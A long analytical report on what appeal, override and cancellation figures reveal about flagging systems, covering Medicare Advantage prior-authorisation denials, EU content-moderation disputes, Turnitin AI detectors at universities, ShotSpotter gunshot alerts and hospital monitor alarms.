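The range narrows when more people appeal. The US health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined requests from June 2024 to move patients into three kinds of facility, mostly after a hospital stay. The overturn rates below come from OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and its companion, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, and the appeal rates from KFF's *Medicare Advantage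 Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last two columns repeat the calculation above.

| Care requested | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All types, 2024** | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| **Skilled nursing facility** | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| **Inpatient rehabilitation** | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
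| **Long-term care hospital** | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Insurers overturned a much higher share of appealed denials for skilled nursing than for long-term hospitals. But patients appealed the hospital denials twice as often, so insurers reversed similar shares of all denials in the two groups, 17% and 13%. The table supports the inspector general's concern about the skilled nursing denials that nobody appealed. Insurers upheld fewer than 1 in 100 of all skilled nursing denials on appeal, so there is almost no evidence that the unappealed ones were right.

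### How much of this is software

Insurers use different mixtures of staff, fixed rules and software to make these denials, and the published figures don't separate the three. A denial is also a decision rather than a flag, so an overturned denial could result from a bad prediction, a careless reviewer, an overly strict rule or a missing document.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns the role of a program called nH Predict. UnitedHealth is the parent company of naviHealth, which handles requests for care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program to deny care, although the company's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth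 Group* (2026), a March order about what evidence the company must hand over.

Overturn rates also can't show whether naviHealth's methods were at fault. NaviHealth processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's review, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal, compared with 95% of denials across all 19 insurers. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials about as often as other denials, insurers overturned about 92% of the denials that naviHealth didn't handle. The reversals are therefore unlikely to have a cause specific to naviHealth or its software.

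### What a random sample found

Finding out how many unappealed denials are wrong requires examining them. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Auditors drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Medical billing experts reviewed the files, and physicians examined those that depended on medical need.

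The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). According to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals. The appeals data alone are consistent with an error rate across all denials of anywhere from about 6% to 99%. The audit's estimate is near the bottom of that range and far below the overturn rate.

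Appeals nevertheless left most of the errors uncorrected. Of every 1,000 denials, about 133 were wrong by the auditors' standard, and insurers had reversed only 28 of those within three months. In one denial that still stood, the insurer had refused an MRI scan for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain that ran down the leg, because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment. Medicare's rules do not require this. The patient would have had a good chance on appeal, since insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed.

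The audit also suggests that many reversals do not correct a clear error. About 6% of denials in 2019 were overturned on appeal, but only an estimated 2.8% were both wrong and reversed within three months. The two figures cover different insurers and periods, and some reversals may have taken longer, but the gap is large enough that I doubt timing explains all of it. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends a test result that the first reviewer never saw.

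The auditors could judge only the records insurers gave them. Medicare's guidance was also unclear about when insurers could apply their own clinical criteria, so officials might have accepted some of the denials the auditors counted as wrong. But the procedure favoured the insurers, because one physician could find that a service was not medically necessary, while a panel of three had to agree before the auditors counted it as necessary.

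Sampling can also expose software faults that no appeal has revealed. In a separate sample of denied payments, the auditors asked about a $108 claim for physical therapy. The insurer's system had picked the wrong tax number for the provider, so the provider appeared to be out of network. The insurer discovered this only because of the auditors' request, and told them that the fault might have affected 163 other claims.

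### Why appealed cases are not typical

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, when a lot depends on the outcome and when someone helps them. In 2024 the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. A Kaiser doctor may settle a disagreement informally with a colleague when a doctor elsewhere would have to file an appeal. If so, the difference in appeal rates is weak evidence of which insurer's denials were better.

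The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.5% to 11.5% between 2019 and 2024, and the overturn rate stayed above 80% in every year. If only people with the strongest cases had been appealing, the overturn rate should have fallen as weaker cases were added. Many people who don't appeal would therefore probably win. This is compatible with the audit, because a denial can be correct on the file the reviewer had and still be overturned once the file is complete. The comparison across years is only suggestive, because the mix of insurers and treatments also changed.

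Insurers have an incentive to reverse denials on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the plan's published quality rating suffers if that reviewer disagrees. KFF suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to grant the ones they receive. The inspector general has offered a more favourable explanation, that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more closely at the first appeal. Either would raise the overturn rate without changing the accuracy of the original decisions.

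The figures for 2025 fit this account. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. The last two programmes don't automatically send upheld denials to an outside reviewer, but they also cover different patients and treatments, so outside review may account for only part of the difference.

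The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage is not evidence that denials improved. The 2025 figure covers only six large insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment because insurers had to publish percentages but not counts. Insurers also did not have to publish how many denials patients appealed, so nobody can repeat the bounds calculation for 2025 from these figures.

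### Contested decisions on European social media

Social media companies make far more decisions than health insurers do, and users contest them in far greater numbers. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them.

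Platforms' lower reversal rate (30%, against 80.7% for insurers) doesn't show that they are more accurate. Contesting the removal of a post probably takes less effort than appealing a medical decision, so more people with weak cases may try. The Commission's announcement also doesn't give the number of uncontested decisions, so the fifty million reversals could be a large or a tiny share of all the decisions platforms made.

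Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, says in its *Transparency Report* that it made 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 on disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Users won 88% of them, but in 7,378 cases the centre decided for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the disputed content. Those defaults are evidence of how well platforms cooperate with the centre, not of whether the platforms' own decisions were right.

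The centre examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59%. That average combines very different kinds of disputes.

| What the platform had done | Decisions after examining the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| **Left reported content up** | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| **Removed a user's content** | nearly 600 | 52% |
| **Suspended an account** | fewer than 150 | 35% |

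The suspension figure, 35%, is the least reliable. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied the content in only a few, sometimes reporting that they couldn't find it. If platforms were more likely to supply content when they expected to win, 35% is too low. If they supplied whatever they could find, the figure may be about right for the cases users brought.

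Disputes about content left up are unusual because they challenge a decision to do nothing. In most settings, a person harmed by a wrongly dismissed flag never finds out, but a user who reported a post can see that it is still online and object. A user's report is not an automated flag, but these cases show that appeals can expose wrongly dismissed warnings as well as wrongly accepted ones, provided someone knows about the dismissal.

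Disputes over content left up are even less typical than most appeals, however. Three campaigning organisations brought about half of those the centre examined, partly to document patterns of hate speech, and won 68% of them. Some of these cases may not have involved a reviewer, because one of the organisations, digiQ, mostly submitted posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platform had never assessed.

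Another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, has a similar gap between its overall results and those based on evidence. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified overall, but 72.1% where it could carry out a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to provide that content, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its reviews are needed, but they also report the lower figure, which supports that argument less strongly.

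Eder and colleagues recommend that platforms use these reversals to adjust their software or retrain reviewers. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaigners' cases but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Reviewers may never learn that an outside body overturned their decisions, in which case they have no reason to treat the next flag differently.

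### What the Adelphi appeals decided

Orion Newby's case at Adelphi University shows how the result of an appeal can depend on who hears it. Michael LaCombe, the official who had made the finding, also heard the first appeal and rejected it. The finding would count as upheld in the university's appeal statistics, although a court later overturned it.

New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline, but a finding must have a rational basis and follow the university's own rules. Marber held that this finding met neither requirement. The finding and the rejection of the appeal both relied on the professor's report, and the professor's later email left them without a valid basis.

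Adelphi argued that only its academic integrity code applied, not the conduct code, which promises students an adviser. Judge Marber held that the conduct code applied too, because nothing in it exempted plagiarism. The university had therefore broken its own rules, Marber found. Marber added that sending an appeal back to the original decision-maker made the right to appeal meaningless.

Newsday reports that Adelphi, in its court filings, called Turnitin reliable and accurate and cited Oelze's experience grading thousands of papers. But the court ruled on how the university reached its finding, so the ruling is no evidence that the flag was wrong. The internal appeal is equally poor evidence of the flag's accuracy.

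Some British complaints about AI detection also succeeded without establishing that a flag was wrong. Times Higher Education describes a postgraduate who failed a module after Turnitin flagged an essay. The university agreed to reconsider the case because the OIA, the complaints body, was concerned that the university had not given detailed reasons. In another case, the OIA criticised a university for not considering whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native English speakers. It found that complaint only partly justified because a separate finding of collusion was reasonable.

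### Reading appeals together with overrides

An override rate measures how often reviewers dismiss flags, and appeals provide some evidence about the flags they accept, so the two are more informative together. In an invented example, software raises 1,000 flags, of which 300 are correct. Each flag that a reviewer accepts leads to a decision against someone. One in five of the people wrongly affected appeals and wins, and nobody else appeals. The last row uses better software, with 950 correct flags out of 1,000.

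| What reviewers do | Override rate | Decisions against people | Wrong decisions | Reversed on appeal | Share of decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept every flag** | 0% | 1,000 | 700 | 140 | 14% |
| **Filter flags carefully** | 68% | 320 | 50 | 10 | 3% |
| **Dismiss flags at random** | 68% | 320 | 224 | 45 | 14% |
| **Accept every flag from better software** | 0% | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1% |

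The overturn rate is 100% in every row because only people with a good case appeal, so it can't be used to distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. The share of all decisions reversed on appeal is more useful because it also reflects how many people appeal.

Frequent reversals on appeal suggest that reviewers who rarely override flags are accepting bad ones. But the reviewers may have done their job properly if people usually win appeals by producing new evidence, or if the organisation concedes to avoid outside review. An organisation can check by recording why it reversed each decision and whether the decisive evidence was already on file when the reviewer decided.

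Many overrides and few reversals suggest that reviewers filter out bad flags, but the same figures could arise if people don't know they can appeal or can't afford to. Awareness and access can change quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, after it began to cover Instagram and account suspensions and more organisations started to submit cases. Platforms' mistakes are very unlikely to have increased ninefold over that period.

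When both figures are low, the software may be accurate enough that reviewers rarely need to intervene, or reviewers may be approving everything while few of the people affected appeal. If only 1 in 70 wrongly affected people appealed in the table's first row, there would be 10 reversals, the same number as with the better software. Reversals can also be rare if the official who made the decision hears the appeal.

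When overrides and reversals are both common, reviewers may be dismissing flags without distinguishing good from bad, as in the third row. This could be a sign of alert fatigue, but careful reviewers could produce the same pattern if the flags were so poor, or the cases so hard, that many mistakes survived a proper check. Also, if half the reviewers dismiss nearly every flag and the other half accept nearly every flag, neither problem will show in the average.

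None of these combinations shows how many correct flags reviewers dismissed. In the example, the careful reviewers dismiss 30 correct flags and those who choose at random dismiss 204, but none of these dismissals leads to an appeal. An organisation would need to check a sample of dismissed flags as well as a sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

Figures on reviewer overrides and on appeals are rarely available for the same system. Allegheny County's child-welfare data included overrides but no appeals, while Anthropic publishes figures on appeals against account bans but not on how often reviewers dismiss a flag. For Medicare Advantage, the public data don't include how often staff depart from a software prediction. The lawsuit over nH Predict may eventually provide some of the missing data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents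 on how the program works, how the company oversees it, and how naviHealth evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who make recommendations about care.

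## Cancelled contracts and changes of supplier

An organisation that is unhappy with a flagging system can switch off the flagging feature, end the contract, or look for another supplier. These decisions suggest different reasons for being unhappy. A university that switches off an AI detector but keeps the same company's plagiarism checker probably objects to the detector's flags. One that leaves the company altogether may object to the price or to how the company handles data. A police department that invites bids for gunshot detection presumably still wants alerts and hopes to get better or cheaper ones.

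### The Washington State memo

When Washington State University dropped Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026, Davis gave instructors an estimate of its false flags. The university had run 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin in autumn 2024. Turnitin puts the detector's false positive rate at 1% to 2%, and Davis wrote that even at 1%, it would have wrongly flagged almost 1,485 pieces.

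This estimate assumes that humans wrote all the work, but AI-written work can't produce a false flag. If students had used AI to write a fifth of it, a 1% rate would give about 1,190 false flags. On the other hand, Davis notes that other studies found higher rates than Turnitin's, especially for students who are neurodivergent or speak English as a second language.

The estimate also doesn't show what share of flags were false, because the memo doesn't include the total number of flags. Suppose the detector catches 80% of AI-written work. If 10% of the submissions were AI-written, it would raise about 11,900 correct flags and 1,340 false ones, so 90% of flags would be correct. If only 1% were AI-written, 45% would be correct. In both cases, a flag would justify a closer look at the essay but wouldn't be enough on its own to justify punishing the student.

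Early usage figures suggest that a fairly high share of Turnitin's flags could be correct if its error rate is right. By mid-May 2023 the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions and rated 9.6% of them as more than 20% AI-written, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Turnitin admits there are some cases of higher false positives*. At most about a tenth of those ratings could be false alarms if the false positive rate is 1%, but up to 42% could be if it is 4%. Turnitin acknowledged at the time that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory, and that false positives were more common when it rated less than 20% of a document as AI-written. It began marking those scores as less reliable, but did not disclose how often they were wrong.

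Davis also reported that 33% of the university's hearing board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted the detector's result without other evidence. The university already prohibited cases based on a detector alone, so some instructors were relying too heavily on the flags. This was part of the reason the university removed the flags. The findings don't show that the students wrote the work themselves.

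Faculty members objected that the memo justified the cancellation largely by citing a use of the detector that was already against the rules. According to *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, some instructors treated a flag as a prompt to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing. Faculty members also asked how the university had measured the student distress that Davis cited, and how representative the complaints were. The published response agreed that faculty generally didn't use the detector as their only evidence. This is compatible with the 33% figure, because a hearing board never sees the flags that a careful instructor checks and drops.

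Without the detector, instructors still have their own suspicions, which may be no more accurate. Davis cites research in which even people experienced with AI mistook at least 4% of human-written texts for AI writing, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its software. The memo concludes that suspicion isn't enough to find a student responsible either.

### Different decisions in Singapore and South Africa

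Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore will switch off its AI detector on 31 December 2026. In an email to faculty quoted in CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026), associate vice-provost Tan Seng Chee called the tools unreliable and argued that they cannot distinguish misconduct from the responsible use of AI that the curriculum requires. The second objection would apply even to a perfect detector, because a correct flag is not grounds for action where students are allowed to use AI.

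Tan also wrote that reviewing ambiguous scores burdens teachers and that investigating cases burns them out. Few organisations cite strain on reviewers as a reason for switching off a system. But Tan was an administrator describing teachers' experience, and CNA's account includes no survey of teachers or figures on their workload.

The Singapore University of Social Sciences disabled Turnitin's AI score on 11 August, according to CNA's *SUSS drops AI detector as more Singapore universities question reliability* (2026). Singapore Management University still uses AI detectors as "one input among several" and has no plans to change. Three other universities in Singapore don't use them, including the Singapore Institute of Technology, which took part in an early pilot and decided against adopting the tool.

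ITWeb asked nine South African universities about AI detection and found them similarly divided. The University of Cape Town disabled its detector in October 2025, and Stellenbosch University did the same at the end of that year. TimesLIVE reports that the University of the Free State switched off Turnitin's detector from 1 July 2026 but kept its plagiarism checks. The University of the Witwatersrand never used a detector. Several others, including Nelson Mandela University and the University of Johannesburg, keep AI detection as an indicator that staff must interpret.

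North-West University, which also kept its detector, told ITWeb that the tool's false positive rate is below 1%, close to the rate Davis used to argue for cancellation. The two universities may therefore disagree more about how much harm a false flag does, and how far they can rely on staff to check it, than about how often the software is wrong.

Universities that switch off a detector still have to find out whether students wrote their essays. Those that have done so mostly plan to rely on other kinds of assessment, such as oral presentations and supervised exams. Johan Steyn, an AI consultant and critic of detectors, acknowledged in an interview with ITWeb that these take more staff time. The University of Cape Town says that removing its detector led to more honest conversations about learning, but ITWeb's report includes no measurements of misconduct or workload before and after the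 change.

### Leaving Turnitin over data

Several British universities are leaving Turnitin for a different reason, concern about how it might use their data. The Tab's *Newcastle University to ditch Turnitin amid AI data controversy* (2026) reports that licence terms the company proposed in July 2026 covered the use of AI tools to process students' work and staff input. Newcastle decided in September not to renew its contract after the 2026/27 academic year, partly because of how Turnitin might use this data. Southampton also chose not to renew, citing a duty to protect data and intellectual property.

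The Tab's *Cambridge and Newcastle among universities to change deals with Turnitin over concerns* (2026) reports that the University of Cambridge refused Turnitin's new terms and will continue under the old ones until July 2027 while it looks into other software. It also reports that Aberystwyth has a contract until 2027 but is offering to help staff who want to switch to another product.

Turnitin replied that it does not train a generative AI model and that the new terms would not take effect before 1 September 2027. Southampton stood by its decision because Turnitin still intended to return to the subject.

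These universities say they object to what Turnitin might do with essays, which would be a concern even if it never wrongly flagged one. Newcastle will lose the plagiarism checker, which Washington State chose to keep. A count of universities "leaving Turnitin" would include both, although Washington State objected to one kind of flag and Newcastle to the contract's terms.

### How New York rated its gunshot alerts

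ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones above the street to detect gunfire. Software classifies each suspicious sound, and a SoundThinking employee then has up to about a minute to confirm or reject it, so police receive only alerts that a person has screened.

New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* examined what officers found when they arrived. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts:

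| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed shooting** | 122 | 13% |
| **Unconfirmed, for lack of evidence** | 771 | 82% |
| **Unfounded, such as firecrackers** | 47 | 5% |

The police department reasonably objected that confirmed shootings are a poor measure of the system's accuracy. Officers may find no casings or witnesses even where someone fired a gun, and evidence that turns up later doesn't change the record made at the scene. Precision was 13% if none of the unconfirmed alerts were real shootings and 95% if all of them were. The lower figure may be slightly too high, because a 911 call reporting a shooting was enough to confirm an alert. The audit can't narrow this range, because the department did not track later confirmations.

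The contract's own measure was worse. It required a score of at least 90%, using this formula:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed by the sensors + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, the sensors missed 25 shootings, and the company's review wrongly dismissed another five. The score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. The company could have reached 90% that month by sending 165 more false alerts. If one in five of the 105 alerts was a confirmed shooting, which matches the best month in the auditors' sample, the system detected 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%.

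If the company missed the target in two months of a quarter, the city received a credit worth two weeks of fees for the borough, but false alerts cost the company nothing. This arrangement encourages over-flagging even more directly than ordinary fear of a miss does.

Precision doesn't measure the main benefit that police claim, which is learning of shootings sooner or when nobody calls. Officers reached the scene of an alert 98 seconds faster on average than they reached gunfire reported by 911 callers. The real gain may be larger, because callers can hesitate before calling. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 33 had no 911 call. Officers spent 427 hours on alerts they couldn't confirm, or about 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings, and twice that if two officers attended. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the 33 involved a victim or led to useful evidence.

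The audit recommended against renewal without a more thorough evaluation, but it did not end the contract. In February 2025 the comptroller refused to register a renewal because the paperwork included an extra one-year option that broke the city's procurement rules, and because the police had not obtained the required legal approvals. New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) states that the audit played no part in this decision. The renewal seems to have gone through soon afterwards, since SoundThinking (2026) reports about $3.5 million in revenue in early 2025 from renewing two delayed contracts with the New York police.

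### A favourable audit in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) was more favourable, finding that 63% of alerts from 2018 to 2023 were "productive", compared with 61% of 911 calls about gunfire. But the auditors counted an alert as productive even if officers recorded that no report was needed, as they did for 45% of alerts. Only 16% led to a report and fewer than 1% to an arrest. The Pittsburgh and New York systems could therefore be similarly accurate, despite their figures of 63% and 13%. Burdelski's *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds* mistakenly says that all the productive alerts led to an arrest or a report.

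The comparison with 911 calls is more informative, because the auditors classified alerts and calls in the same way. The sensors were about as good a source as residents, and police were on their way about 63% sooner after an alert than after a call. But 911 calls about gunfire fell by about half between 2017 and 2024. A city spokesperson told Burdelski that residents may assume someone else will call. If some residents call less because they know the sensors are there, the city would miss fewer shootings without ShotSpotter than the share reported only by ShotSpotter suggests.

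The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that, during a pilot in Durham, North Carolina, ShotSpotter gave an alert for only 26 of 52 serious incidents, while 911 callers reported 50. The median police response was still 1.2 minutes faster during the pilot.

### Decisions about ShotSpotter in 2026

In several cities that reconsidered ShotSpotter in 2026, police leaders and elected officials wanted different things.

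| City | Decision | Position of police leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **New Orleans** | No contract after an eight-month trial | Recommended stopping |
| **Denver** | Let the contract expire and seek bids | Open to another supplier |
| **Detroit** | Extend for nine months while comparing bids | Want gunshot detection from any supplier |
| **Cambridge, Massachusetts** | End the contract | Wanted to keep ShotSpotter |

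Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that New Orleans had dropped ShotSpotter more than a decade earlier, partly because authorities couldn't show that it reduced crime. The city began trying it again in one police district in June 2025. Hoodline's *ShotSpotter Flops in New Orleans* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, reports that police told the council in March 2026 that they would not recommend a long-term contract, citing other budget priorities and doubts about how much the system added to 911 calls. Keeping it would have cost about $350,000 a year.

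An analysis by Innocence & Justice Louisiana, an outside group, supports the second reason. According to Hoodline, the group found 1,399 alerts for 1,010 incidents, and 24.3% of the incidents led to a police report. Officers spent an estimated 932 hours responding. Only four of the 14 life-threatening scenes had no matching 911 call. Without the alerts, police might have found those four late or not at all, and the total response time works out to about 233 hours for each. The group had no records of evidence or later case outcomes, and including them could make the alerts look more useful.

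Axios' *Denver police explore ShotSpotter alternatives* (2026) reports that Denver's ShotSpotter contract expires on 31 December 2026 and that the city plans to invite bids from possible suppliers. Between 2020 and June 2026, police connected 25,217 alerts to 655 arrests and 721 recovered guns. In Denver7's *Denver police letting ShotSpotter contract expire after more than a decade* (2026), the department says only that it is considering whether another supplier could offer greater benefits. A neighbourhood leader asked whether the real reason was the budget or the technology, which remains unclear from the department's explanation.

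Denver police had already stopped responding to every alert. According to Denver7 (2026), officers respond only if the system detects at least three shots, someone also calls 911, or the alert comes from an area police consider a hotspot. This resembles raising a threshold, since alerts that meet any of these conditions are probably more likely to be real shootings. But the rule gives up some of the system's main advantage. If someone fires one shot outside a hotspot and nobody calls, the police receive an alert and don't go. The rule also makes it harder to learn how often the ignored alerts are right, because no officer visits the scene.

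Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, explained the decision to seek bids by telling a council committee that ShotSpotter was the only product available when the city began using it, but that there are now alternatives. Warren (2026), in *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology*, reports that the system gave an alert for 60 of 135 gun homicides in its coverage area in 2025. Police had closed 26 of those 60 cases. The figures would be more useful if they included how many of the other 75 cases were closed. Some of those 75 killings may have happened indoors, where sensors are less likely to detect them.

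On 30 June the council voted five to four to approve the extension, at a cost of about $2.1 million. Opponents said the money would do more good elsewhere and raised concerns about profiling and surveillance. A mother told the meeting that ShotSpotter had saved her seven-year-old son after a shooting. WXYZ's *City council approves extending ShotSpotter contract in Detroit through March 2027* (2026) reports that her testimony and support from police commanders influenced the vote. One rescue can justify many wasted trips, but a single case can't show how often such rescues happen.

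Cambridge's council ended its ShotSpotter contract although the city manager and acting police commissioner supported the system. Fox News' *Northeastern city votes to end ShotSpotter contract for gunfire-detection tech* reports that police cited 11 occasions when the system detected gunfire that nobody had reported to 911. Critics objected to false positives, which better precision would have reduced, but also to over-policing and possible links between the company and federal immigration enforcement.

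### Chicago before and after removal

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024, when Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the contract despite the city council's attempt to keep it. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reports that University of Chicago researchers later found police response times had improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had used the system. This may be because officers were no longer busy with unproductive alerts.

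Pittsburgh found that police respond faster to ShotSpotter alerts than to 911 calls about gunfire. Officers may still be arriving later at everything else, and an audit that compares only these two sources of gunfire reports wouldn't measure that delay.

The Chicago result is still weak evidence of cause. Other things changed over the same period. WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* describes one such change, and less violence could also have left officers with more time. A comparison with areas that never had ShotSpotter would help to separate the two explanations, but CBS News' account doesn't include one.

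The removal was unpopular despite the faster responses. In November 2026 more than 72% of voters supported a non-binding proposal to restart gunshot detection. The council then voted 43 to 7 to press for a new contract within 30 days, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. The mayor insisted on a trial first. SoundThinking is among the companies that will take part, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

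Chicago's invitation to suppliers requires 95% accuracy and alerts within 60 seconds, according to WTTW News. The accuracy target is useful only if the city defines accuracy carefully, because under New York's formula a supplier could reach 95% by sending enough false alerts.

### Why organisations leave

Cost and timing affect many of these decisions. Washington State cancelled mid-semester because its subscription was up for renewal and it could drop the AI feature then. A police department may tolerate poor alerts for years and act only when the contract is about to expire. The date of a cancellation therefore shows little about when confidence fell. Missed and delayed renewals reduced SoundThinking's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 by about $2.2 million, and SoundThinking (2026) attributes its weaker outlook partly to a difficult economy and slower purchasing. The company has an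 interest in blaming budgets rather than its product, but cities also cite budgets.

Legal problems can stop a renewal even if nobody has judged the system's accuracy, as they did for a time in New York. In Detroit, an appeals court ruled in October 2025 that the city had given residents too little time to comment on an earlier contract. The risk of lawsuits may also have influenced universities. The Adelphi ruling came weeks before Washington State's memo, but Davis doesn't mention it, so any connection is a guess.

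Publicity may also influence these decisions. NTU faced a public dispute in 2025 over three students accused of misusing AI, although it did not answer when CNA asked whether detectors had contributed to any accusations. Universities also watch each other. Davis listed six American universities that had banned the use of Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, and Tan referred to emerging practice elsewhere. If universities copy one another's decisions, ten cancellations are much weaker evidence about a detector than ten independent evaluations.

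Keeping a system doesn't prove confidence in it either. Cleveland planned to let its ShotSpotter contract lapse and expand its use of products from a rival, Flock Safety. The city shelved the plan after residents raised concerns about federal access to Flock, then renewed ShotSpotter for a year, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Shotspotter gunshot detection tech approved for another year in Cleveland*. *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all* (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026) reports that the system in New Bedford, Massachusetts, stayed on after the contract expired. Police there had confirmed just under a quarter of alerts over five years, according to The New Bedford Light, and the city was in new talks with the company. Sacramento, by contrast, renewed for five years with its police department's support and only one vote against, according to The Denver Gazette's *Sacramento extends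 controversial gunshot-detection tech for $2.6 million*.

Washington State cited false flags among its reasons for cancelling, and critics of the system in Cambridge also cited them, but there is little sign that front-line reviewers drove any of these decisions. At Washington State, the pressure came from students' complaints and from hearing boards, which review instructors' accusations rather than the flags. Some of the instructors who reviewed flags wanted to keep them. In New Orleans, the police department recommended stopping, but the published reasons came from its leaders. Former Chicago police superintendent Eddie Johnson told CBS News that 99% of officers on the street would say ShotSpotter made their work more efficient. He was giving his impression rather than survey results, and patrol officers might disagree.

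Officers in New York didn't show distrust either. They went to all 940 alerts in June 2023 and arrived in under four minutes on average, although they could confirm a shooting in only about one in eight. But dispatchers sent them, so we can't tell whether they would have gone by choice. The Delphi public health reviewers were free to stop reading their alerts, and they did, though no one cancelled a contract.

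## Remedies that reduce false and repeated alerts

An organisation can change what reaches its reviewers without replacing its flagging software. It can raise the threshold, delay alerts by a few seconds, hide repeats, remove alerts that nobody acts on, or rank the rest by severity. Any of these changes can also hide a real problem. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, which have usually counted alarms and much less often measured whether staff respond better to the ones that remain.

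### Wider alarm limits

On a bedside monitor, the threshold is the reading at which an alarm sounds. A pulse oximeter, for example, measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying as a percentage of the maximum, and a common alarm threshold is 90%. Lowering the threshold removes alarms for slight dips, but the monitor then fails to flag some real problems.

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, covers eight studies of ways to reduce alarms. Only one was a randomised trial of a lower blood oxygen limit for triggering alarms. In a recovery room, a limit of 85% instead of 90% produced 61% fewer alarms. But 6% of patients with the lower limit had a true oxygen shortage lasting over a minute, compared with 2% of the others. Some of the alarms at 90% probably led staff to rouse a patient or give oxygen before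 the level fell further. Such an alarm could easily look useless in a log, because the patient was soon fine.

Researchers can also apply new alarm limits to old recordings. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes an analysis of over 150,000 hours of readings from general wards, in which an oxygen saturation limit of 80% gave 88% fewer alarms than a limit of 88%. This method puts no patient at risk, but it can't show what would have happened to patients whose nurses got no alarm at 85%.

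After a children's unit changed its alarm limits for heart and breathing rates, alarms fell by 21%, according to *Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation*. Staff then checked 57 calls to the rapid response team and eight respiratory emergencies for any that the new limits had missed. Every patient whose readings were outside the old limits was outside the new ones too. That is reassuring, but even if all 65 patients had been outside the old limits, so small a sample could not rule out that the new limits miss up to about 4.5% of such emergencies. The check also used readings from the time of the emergency, so the old limits might still have given an earlier warning.

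Alarm limits can also vary by patient. In a 56-bed intensive care unit, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) tested software that helps nurses customise these limits (*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*). Medium-priority alarms fell by 9.3% to 15.9%.

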